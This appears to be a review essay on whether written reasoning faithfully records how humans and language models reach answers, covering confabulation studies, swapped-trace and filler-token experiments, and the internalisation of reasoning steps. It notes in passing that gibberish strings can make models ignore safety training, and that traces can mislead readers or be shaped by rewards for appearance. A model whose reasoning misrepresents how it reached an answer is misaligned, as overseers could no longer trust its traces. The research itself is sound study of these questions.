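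*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which some people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it.

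People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting what they said later, they noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Making the two faces less alike didn't make the swap easier to notice. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found both kinds equally detailed, emotional and confident. In some explanations that followed a swap, people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone makes up an explanation without realizing it.

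Petter Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. Some people praised a smile that only the face they had originally chosen had, so not every explanation was a confabulation; some still contained a memory of the real choice. True and invented explanations sounded equally convincing, which is probably the most important result because it means that a listener can't tell them apart by how they sound.

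### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson with an account of when people's reports are reliable. They argue that someone thinking aloud says what is in her short-term memory. But explaining a choice may require information that was never there, such as how the order of items in a row affected her judgment, and she then has to infer it because she can't remember it.

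On this account, what people report depends heavily on when and how they are asked. Early experiments seemed to show that people could learn a rule without being aware of it, but in many of them the researchers asked vague questions, such as what the experiment was about, and sometimes only after further trials. When researchers asked specific questions immediately after learning, they generally found that people were aware of the rule, or of a similar one that also worked. In one experiment, people wrote down their thoughts as they went, and their behavior changed on the trial where they first wrote a correct hypothesis.

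Ericsson and Simon also distinguish incomplete reports from false ones. Quick recognition and well-practiced steps may never enter short-term memory, so people leave them out, but what they do report can still be accurate. This account can explain away almost any false report by supposing that the person never attended to the relevant information, so it makes a testable prediction only when there is independent evidence of what the person was attending to.

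The account predicts that thinking aloud will barely affect performance but explaining will change it. Its reasoning is that people who think aloud say only what they are already thinking. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in 2011 by pooling 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to make tasks take longer.

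Having to explain something changes how a person thinks about it, which fits the evidence that students learn more when they explain a text to themselves. An explanation can therefore improve performance without accurately recording how the person would otherwise have thought.

### When talking makes people worse

Describing something can also make people worse at recognizing it. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had some of them describe the robber while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing, on the theory that the description interferes with a visual memory that words capture badly.

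Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report published in 2014. The drop was only 4 points when people described the robber right after the video, but 16 points when they waited 20 minutes. The effect is real but smaller than first reported. Part of it may come from caution rather than memory loss. The lineup always included the robber, so people would also have scored lower if describing him had only made them more likely to say he wasn't there.

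The evidence of harm is weaker for insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly. Schooler and others reported in 1993 that talking while working on such problems made people less likely to solve them, but had no effect on ordinary logical problems. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg later found no such harm when people thought aloud while working out how to attach a candle to a wall. The near-zero average in the pooled studies also suggests that any harm from simply thinking aloud is limited to particular tasks.

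### Language models on the same tasks

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this research to look for tasks on which written reasoning would make language models perform worse. They adapted six experiments in which verbal thinking had hurt people's performance, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first.

In one task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. In another, the model saw a face and had to find another picture of the same person among five faces that all fit the same verbal description. The table shows some results from these and two other tasks.

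| Task | Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules (chance 50%) | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Matching faces (chance 20%) | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Spotting a contradiction (chance 50%) | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 68.2% |
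| Choosing the best apartment, close calls (chance 25%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 62% |

Reasoning lowered nearly every model's score on the hidden rules and all six models' scores on the faces, although one of the drops on faces was not statistically significant.

The third task where reasoning consistently hurt performance was learning to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten, and the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o got feedback after every guess and went through the list up to 15 times. It needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the whole list when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight correct out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the one feature. People who explain as they learn categories make the same mistake. Telling the model firmly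 to match license plates removed the disadvantage.

The other three tasks did not reliably produce the human pattern, and Liu and colleagues offer a reason for each. People in the original contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have seen a great deal of it. People are better at judging how far a glass can tilt before the water reaches the rim when they imagine the movement. Models probably can't do this, and reasoning made no significant difference to their performance. People choosing between apartments have to remember dozens of features, but a model can reread the list and add them up. These explanations are reasonable, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could also account for the differences.

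The study's main limitation here is that almost all its models reasoned because a prompt told them to. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been trained to reason. It scored 57.7% on a sample of the hidden-rule problems, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. But these are different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning, let alone from training to reason.

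Studies of newer models also find that reasoning sometimes hurts, though on different tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was given one example and scored 0.899 with thinking mode off and 0.819 with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) linked longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answers, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so length itself seems to cause some of them.

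Overriding a model's first response can help when that response is biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on Liu and colleagues' result on hidden rules. It found that reasoning reduced some measured social biases, which may depend on similar learned associations.

Cases where written reasoning makes a model worse are evidence against the strictest version of the separate-layer view. Text with no influence on the answer could not have lowered GPT-4o's score on the hidden rules by 23 points. In the vehicle task, the errors followed the kind of general pattern that people look for when they explain, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length.

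The human experiments show that explaining can be a separate skill from doing, but not that it always is. They also don't show which kind of human report a reasoning trace resembles. In the stocking and face experiments, people explained their choices after making them. A model writes its trace before answering, as people do when they think aloud, but people who think aloud mostly report thoughts they would have had anyway, while a model may need the text to reach the answer. Training may also have rewarded the model for how the text looks. A convincing trace could therefore be the working that led to the answer, a confabulation, or some of each, and only experiments on the model can determine which.

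## The case that the written reasoning is a separate layer

Researchers can test whether the content of a reasoning trace matters by training a model on traces written for other problems. If the model learns to solve problems as well from these traces as from correct ones, it can't be learning from what they state. Researchers have tried this on mazes and on school arithmetic, where a program can check every step, and the results differed between the two.

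### A trace that doesn't have to mean anything

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue most fully for this view in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that models score higher when they write text before answering, but argue that the text can help the model without meaning what a reader takes it to mean. They leave open whether some traces have a readable meaning, but say that traces don't need one and that any meaning we find may be a coincidence of what was in the training data.

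The argument starts from the way developers train these models. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so nothing holds the steps to their ordinary meaning. The text sounds like a person working because the model learned from text that people wrote. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T and some added text A, all that training requires is

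P(correct answer, given T and A) > P(correct answer, given T alone)

Written reasoning can strongly affect a model even if it means nothing to a reader. For example, people have found strings of gibberish that make models ignore their safety training. On this view, reasoning training would teach the model to write whatever text helps it with each task.

The practical worry is that written reasoning leads people to trust answers they shouldn't. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, in their own experiment, people who saw a reasoning trace beside an answer accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. They recommend checking the answer itself and ignoring how convincing the reasoning sounds.

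Their position covers only what a user can learn by reading the trace, and leaves open how the tokens help the model internally. It also excludes the summaries that companies show in place of the full trace, and the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, which have to be in a form the tool can use.

One argument from Kambhampati and colleagues is weak. DeepSeek had presented an "aha moment" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight, and they reply that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change, since the only difference after "aha" is one more token in its input. But one token can change a lot, as the experiments with "Okay" showed. The model's activations might also reflect a discovered error before it writes "aha", and only experiments can show whether they do.

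### Solving a maze with another maze's search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The reasoning traces they trained on came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always picks the one with the lowest total of two numbers, the steps taken from the start and the distance left to the goal if there were no walls. It then adds that cell's open neighbors to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. For example, a cell 4 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has a total of 4 + 5 = 9, so A* visits it before a cell with a total of 11.

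The trace records every addition and every visit. A program can therefore replay it and catch any step that breaks the rules, such as visiting a wall.

One model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and correct paths. Another trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each maze paired with the trace of a different maze. A third trained without traces. The training mazes had no loops.

| Traces in training | New mazes of the same type | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
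|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces and far better than the model trained without traces. When the researchers trained on mazes with randomly placed walls instead, the swapped-trace model scored 89.1% on new mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for the correct-trace model. A second run from different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

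Correct paths didn't always have valid traces either. On familiar random-wall mazes, 81.1% of the first model's correct paths had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then rewarded this model for correct paths, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 98%, so rewarding answers can make traces worse but doesn't always.

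A search through a different maze contains no information about where this maze's walls are, but it could still help in at least two ways. Writing thousands of tokens gives the model more computation before it has to choose a path, and even a swapped trace shows how cells connect and how a search spreads. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize consistency, because models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Training another model on meaningless filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

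### Checking school arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues asked the same questions about arithmetic. Their problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems in the style of school exercises. Here is their example in plainer words:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- The number of manatees in the salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
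- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does the salt marsh have?

All arithmetic wraps around at 23, the way hours wrap around at 12, so 18 + 21 = 39 becomes 16. A correct trace runs as follows:

- ilea per manatee = 18
- manatees = 3 + 18 = 21
- glands per manatee = 21
- organs per manatee = 21 + 18 = 16
- organs in the marsh = 21 × 16 = 14

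The walruses are irrelevant. The problem never mentions organs per manatee, so the model has to know that ilea and glands are both organs.

The checker tests the quantities and arithmetic in each step, whether the trace defines each name before using it, and whether the last step gives what the question asked for. It doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so a few traces that it marks valid end in wrong answers. A separate comparison determines whether the final answer is right.

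Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only correct traces without unnecessary steps. They then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The breakdown of errors suggests that the last figure is not strong evidence that the answers come from somewhere other than the written steps. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Nearly half of these traces failed on form, mostly because the checker couldn't parse them. In one, the model wrote "U" for a quantity it had never defined. In 377 others, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the mistake made no difference to the value. For example, one step added 7 to an owl's cells instead of its organs, but both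 were 0. In another 119 of the 377, a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of the mistake.

In these cases the written calculation still leads to the written answer, so we don't need to assume hidden reasoning to explain it. With only 23 possible values, and zero coming up often, some mistakes will cancel by luck, and looking only at correct answers selects the traces where they did. Fewer mistakes would cancel with ordinary numbers. A valid trace also remained a good predictor of a correct answer. At 23 operations, the model answered correctly 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% when it wasn't.

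The result does show that a correct answer is poor evidence of correct steps when problems are harder than those in training. More than half of the invalid traces would have looked fine to someone who checked the arithmetic without comparing it with the problem.

### Swapping and shuffling the steps

The more direct test is to damage the training traces, as with the mazes. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces taken from other problems and another on answers alone. They also trained models on traces in which the words and symbols of the first part were shuffled and the rest was intact.

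| Traces in training | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
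| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so scores of 15–18% show almost no ability.

The swapped model gives the clearest case of a trace that contributes nothing to the answer. One problem states that there are 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and asks for the total. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings, all equal to 0, and then answered 7. This is correct, since 13 + 17 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. The model must have worked this out without writing it down, so a model can reason internally even when its written trace is invalid.

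But easy problems raise the 81.7% figure. Nearly half of the test problems have four operations or fewer, and the swapped model solved almost all of those. Its accuracy fell to 30% at 11 operations and 20% at 15. The model trained without traces did slightly better both overall and at 15 operations, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces greatly improved accuracy on the same problems.

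This is very different from the mazes, where swapped traces helped a great deal. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the grid's layout but not its size, whereas longer arithmetic problems need more sequential steps. That fits the theory about limited computation in a single pass. The model can solve a short problem in one pass whatever the trace contains, but for a long one it needs intermediate results that it can read back. Testing the swapped maze models on longer searches than those in training would be a good check on this explanation.

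The shuffled traces are harder to interpret. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences cost almost nothing, although none of the model's traces passed the checker. This sounds more dramatic than it is. The checker rejects any trace with a block it can't parse, so all of these traces were bound to fail, even though most of their sentences were normal. (The researchers shuffled whole sentences, so the 10% setting scrambled about 21% of the tokens.)

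The jumbled block also keeps most of its information. In the manatee problem, the 30% setting jumbles the first two sentences, but the numbers 18 and 21 remain. In one test problem, the model's later steps used the values 13 and 22 from its jumbled block, and both were right. In another, it used a 5 from the block where it needed 19, which led to a wrong answer. The model seems to have used what it wrote, even though people would struggle to read it. Accuracy fell steeply as the jumbled part grew.

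This supports Kambhampati and colleagues on readability, since a useful trace can be unreadable. It also counts against any stronger claim that the trace's content is irrelevant, because the model needed traces that contained information about the problem when the problems were long.

### What survives of the case for planning

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created iGSM and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They argued that their model had learned to reason and plan ahead, and gave several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

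Good evidence supports the claim that the model learned a method and not just a stock of solution patterns. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion different patterns, far more than a small model could memorize, and the researchers kept the test patterns out of training. Counting a solution as correct only if every step was valid, they reported 76.8% at 23 operations, though the model had trained on no more than 15. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and got only 39.7%, and nobody has explained the gap. Even the lower figure is far too high for guessing. The method works somewhat beyond the model's training and then becomes unreliable.

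Short solutions are weaker evidence that the model plans. Ye and colleagues found that their model almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need, and inferred that it must identify the necessary quantities before starting the solution. Puduppully and colleagues responded by training a model on traces that calculated every quantity. At 15 operations, only 40% of this model's traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original. So the habit of skipping unnecessary steps comes from the training data. This alone doesn't refute the claim that the model plans, because a model with that habit still has to identify which steps to skip.

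Their better objection is that every training question asks for the last quantity in the chain, which nothing else depends on. A model that always headed for the end of the chain would therefore look as if it were planning for the question. To test this, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. When the question was about the manatees' salivary glands, the two organ totals were unnecessary, but the model tended to calculate them anyway. It almost never calculated anything about the walruses. In problems with many irrelevant sentences, the share of correct answers with an unnecessary step rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

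About 90% of the correct answers to changed questions still had no unnecessary steps, so Puduppully and colleagues go too far in concluding that the short solutions result from how the questions are posed. The model may have produced some of these answers by working toward the end of the chain and stopping when it reached the requested quantity, but it does adjust its steps to the question most of the time.

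Ye and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Before the model had written any of its solution, a probe could tell with at least 93% accuracy whether a given quantity would be needed. That figure is for the easier of their two problem sets, and it holds even for changed questions. In more than half of the cases where the model went on to calculate something unnecessary, the probe had already classed it as necessary. Puduppully and colleagues didn't repeat this work, so the finding stands. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, but the matching mistakes make it more likely that the model does.

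If Ye and colleagues are right, their model plans internally and calculates in its written reasoning. A reader who took that reasoning for a full record would be misled, because it omits the planning. But the calculation still happens there, so the written reasoning is incomplete rather than a separate layer.

In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) objects that the problems are "extremely unnatural". The objection applies equally to using these problems as evidence against reasoning.

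### Dots in place of words

If extra tokens help for reasons unrelated to their meaning, a row of dots should help too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this on a problem called 3SUM. The model receives a list such as 05, 75, 22, 13 and must determine whether any three items add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. The items 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0.

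A small transformer with 34 million parameters solved these problems perfectly when it wrote dots before answering. Without dots, its accuracy was low, even after five times as much training. The dots help because the model can process them all at once. At each dot it can add one pair of items, and in the next layer it can check whether a third item completes the sum.

But the model learned to use the dots only when its training also included traces that listed the sums of all the pairs. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use them. Dots also can't replace such traces. When the model writes an intermediate result such as "21", the result goes back in at the first layer and the model can build on it, but a dot carries no result because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Pfau and colleagues note that even with dots, a transformer can solve only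 problems in TC0, the same complexity class that limits it when it answers immediately.

Older commercial models gained nothing from dots, but some recent large models benefit from them without being trained to. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, finding 3da − 79 requires computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. The model got 31% right when it answered immediately and 61% with filler between the question and the answer. Other gains were smaller. Accuracy rose only from 21% to 24% when the model had to recall two facts and add them.

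The researchers could read many of the intermediate values from the model's activations at the dots. They also replaced the stored activations there with ones from a problem that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. So the model computes at the dots, and its answer partly depends on that computation.

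These experiments show that when writing a trace raises accuracy, the trace's content isn't necessarily the cause. Brauer and colleagues also report a result less favorable to the separate-layer view. With dots, the intermediate values were spread across the positions in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, as if it had stretched a single pass across them. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, so on this task, at least, the calculation proceeded in step with the text.

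### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on one kind of problem. A model trained only on iGSM has learned nothing about the word "manatee" beyond how it appears in those problems. A large pretrained model has learned what words and numbers mean from a huge amount of text, so the content of a trace could matter more. It can also do more in a single pass, so it can solve more problems without a trace.

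Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using 50,000 loop-free mazes and traces in ordinary English.

| Traces in training | New mazes of the same type | Long corridors | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| From other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

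The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy on familiar mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on paths alone did that too, so the gain can't be attributed to the swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces added 21 points and swapped ones added nothing. In the caves, both kinds of trace made the model worse. The results therefore don't reproduce the most surprising finding from the small models, that an irrelevant trace is about as good as a correct one.

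Other results on pretrained models support the view more. Kambhampati and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and found that training on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than training on correct traces. They also cite another group that trained a model on mathematics traces full of wrong calculations and still improved it a great deal over its starting point.

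That last result has another explanation. A pretrained model already knows how to calculate, and it may learn from the traces the habit of writing out and checking its steps, which even traces with wrong numbers can teach. The model could then write sensible steps of its own and rely on them. The result therefore shows what the model needed in order to learn, but not whether it uses the steps it later writes.

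Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a way to measure that use. They replace a model's trace with one of the same length from an unrelated task and see how much less probable its original answer becomes. If p is the answer's probability after the original trace and q its probability after the irrelevant one, the score is

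(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.91, so the content of the trace mattered a lot. If both are 0.9, the score is 0, and any trace of that length would have worked as well. To test the measure on a known bad case, the researchers took a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo that already wrote reasoning and trained it on traces swapped between three kinds of task. For example, questions about dates were paired with reasoning about maps of islands.

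## Whether the gain remains when the model answers at once

If a model has learned something from its training traces that it can use without writing out its reasoning, it should do better even when it has to answer immediately. A fair comparison has a copy trained on traces and a copy trained only on answers both answer directly, just as students took the later tests without being asked to explain.

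An experimenter can make a model answer directly by writing the start of its reply, so that only the answer is left to write, or by training it to put its answer first. A prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning guarantees much less, because the model may reason anyway. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, trained vision-language models on traces with three stages: what the picture shows, what is going on, and which social norm applies. They then tested the models with a prompt that didn't mention the stages. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at working out what a speaker meant rose from 38.5% to 43.1% after training, and they concluded that the model had internalized the stages. But the model could still have written out the stages, since the prompt didn't prevent it. No-think mode has the same weakness, since Qwen3-8B learned to write 7,200 tokens in it.

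### Explanations the model never has to write

Before developers trained models to reason at length, several groups used explanations purely as a training aid. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, cited research on human self-explanation as one reason to try this. They put a simulated agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object when the sizes and textures came in pairs. During training, the environment also supplied sentences about which features made a choice right or wrong, and a separate output of the network learned to predict these sentences.

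Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time when tested without them, while agents trained on rewards alone stayed near chance in the three-dimensional version. Training agents to predict the explanations also worked better than giving them the explanations to read.

In another experiment, the right object was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could earn its reward by attending to any one of these features. The explanations mentioned only one. When Lampinen and colleagues then made each feature point to a different object, the agents followed the feature from their explanations more than 85% of the time. Agents trained without explanations mostly followed color. The explanations had changed what the agents learned to look for, much as explaining can draw a student's attention to the structure of a problem. But a program that knew the answer wrote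 the explanations, so they also gave the agents information that the rewards provided only indirectly.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used the same idea with language models. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote a short rationale, or reason for the answer, for each training question. Models with 220 million parameters then learned to give the answer when the input began with one tag and the rationale when it began with another. The training minimized

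total loss = answer loss + λ × rationale loss

where each loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct text, and λ sets how much the rationales count. In tests the input had only the answer tag, so the model wrote no rationale.

The baseline models were trained only on the answers and also answered directly. To beat a baseline trained on all the available examples, the models trained with rationales needed 12.5% of the examples on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, 25% on a harder test of the same kind, 75% on commonsense questions, and 80% on arithmetic word problems. The saving may have been smallest in arithmetic because a model can learn missing knowledge from rationales more easily than it can learn the results of calculations in advance. The models trained with rationales also had more text to learn from, which may have helped them.

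A small model trained on rationales may learn something other than their logic. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on rationales from a larger one, placing them either before or after the answer. A model that has learned to answer first can stop before writing the rationale. The table gives average accuracy across the three models and three sets of commonsense questions.

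| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |
| Answer, then a few key words | 74.2% |

The models did better when they answered first than when they wrote their rationales first. When the words in the training rationales were shuffled, models that wrote the rationale first did far worse, but models that answered first were barely affected. For example, one question asked whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. Its rationale contained words such as "strength" and "throw", and training on these in any order seems to have been enough to link the question to its answer. The key words in the last row were those that most influenced the answers of a model that wrote its rationale first.

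So training on rationales improved direct answers, but apparently by strengthening associations rather than teaching a method. Associations can help a lot with commonsense questions, but they are less likely to help with a long calculation, where the model needs particular intermediate values.

### Explaining a given answer in its own words

In all of these experiments, a program or a larger model supplied the explanations, which resembles giving students ready-made ones. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) came closest to the human studies in *Post-Reasoning*. They gave each of ten open models about 3,500 mathematics problems with the correct answers and had it write its own justification for each answer, as children did in Siegler's experiment when they explained why a correct answer was right. They then trained the model on those justifications but not on the answers. In the tests, the model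 stated its answer before any justification.

Telling a model to justify its answer afterward helps even without training, so the table shows that condition separately. I averaged the results across the ten models.

| Test | Direct answer | Told to justify afterward | Trained on its own justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 (middle school competition) | 15.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| AMC 12 (high school competition) | 10.0% | 12.0% | 13.3% |
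| GSM8K (school word problems) | 27.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.1% | 43.3% | 44.4% |

Training on self-explanation added between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points to the gain from the prompt alone. The prompt helps even though the justification comes after the answer. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model preparing its answer also computes things it will need for the text that follows, so having to justify the answer changes how the model computes it. Asking for a summary after the answer instead of a justification worked less well on GPQA (32.6%, compared with 35.9%).

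The results are consistent with a small benefit from self-explanation, but they don't establish one, because the main comparison is with the same model before training, not with a copy trained on the answers to those 3,500 problems. Some of the gain could come from further training on any kind of mathematics.

Mistral-Small scored 45.2% on GPQA after training on its own justifications and 36.4% after training on a stronger model's. This resembles the finding that students learn more from their own explanations than from ready-made ones, but on three other tests the difference was less than one point.

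### Removing the steps gradually

A more forceful approach is to teach a model to write its steps and then remove them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this with long multiplication. For 12 × 34, the trace is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. Once the model could write the full trace, they deleted the trace's first token from the training examples and continued training, then deleted the next, and so on until only the problem and the answer remained. They deleted several tokens at a time from longer traces. Deleting too many at once made the method less effective, probably because the model had to learn too much in a single step.

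After training on written steps, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, could multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. A copy trained from the start on problems and answers alone scored zero. Both copies answered directly, so the 99-point difference must come from training on the steps. This is the clearest evidence that training on written reasoning can give a model an ability it can use without writing out the steps.

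The method worked less well on school word problems.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Writes its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

When answering word problems at once, Mistral kept 43% of the gain from writing out its steps, and Phi-3 kept only 7%. Word problems are probably harder to solve this way than long multiplication partly because each needs its own sequence of operations, while multiplication always follows the same procedure. A single pass can also do only a limited amount of computation. When multiplying eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to work without any written steps, although it stayed above 70% accuracy with some of them removed.

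Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that gradual removal can work for parity. Suppose the answer is the parity of 16 of the 30 input bits. Their model combines those 16 bits in pairs to get 8 parities, then 4, then 2, then the answer, rather than keeping a running parity. The first stage of training shows all the intermediate parities. Each later stage blanks out the lowest level still showing, so the next layer of the network has to work from values that the layers below it have computed internally. After four stages, a four-layer network got every test example right from the input bits alone.

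The number of examples this takes grows only polynomially with input length, as it does with written steps. The model still needs the steps to learn parity, but it can then answer without them.

This doesn't contradict the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, because the number of layers isn't fixed. Doubling the number of bits that affect the answer requires one more layer. Huang and colleagues also built much of the solution into the network. They assigned each layer its own level, allowed each step to use only lower levels, and kept the blanked positions as working space. The proof shows that such a network can internalize steps, but it gives little evidence about whether ordinary training would lead to this.

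### What happens to an agent's direct choices

Ordinary reasoning training is not designed to make the model carry out the steps internally, but it may still improve direct answers. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents, models that choose one action after another. The agents did household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), and tasks that involve calling software functions (BFCL).

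At each step, the prompt contained the task, the agent's previous actions and their results. The researchers either let the model write a trace before its action or supplied the opening action tag themselves, which forced the model to name an action immediately.

Training used traces followed by actions, yet the model's actions improved in parallel with and without a trace. The model also increasingly chose the same action either way. On tasks outside the training data, writing a trace still helped, but its advantage stayed about the same as training went on. To check that this wasn't just noise from long sequences of actions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the two proposed actions at the same point in a task. The share of cases in which it preferred the action with a trace also stayed flat. Its judgments agreed with people's in 93 of 100 cases the researchers checked.

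Liu and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning trace with a random one that supported a different action. Models from later in training were more likely to stick with the action they would have chosen without reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that the action depends more on the prompt and less on the reasoning as training continues.

The agent's resistance to the trace may instead reflect greater competence. A trace from another situation is bad advice, and an agent that knows what to do should ignore it, so we would see the same resistance if training had simply made the agent more competent. The result shows that the trace had less influence, but it doesn't establish whether that was a fault.

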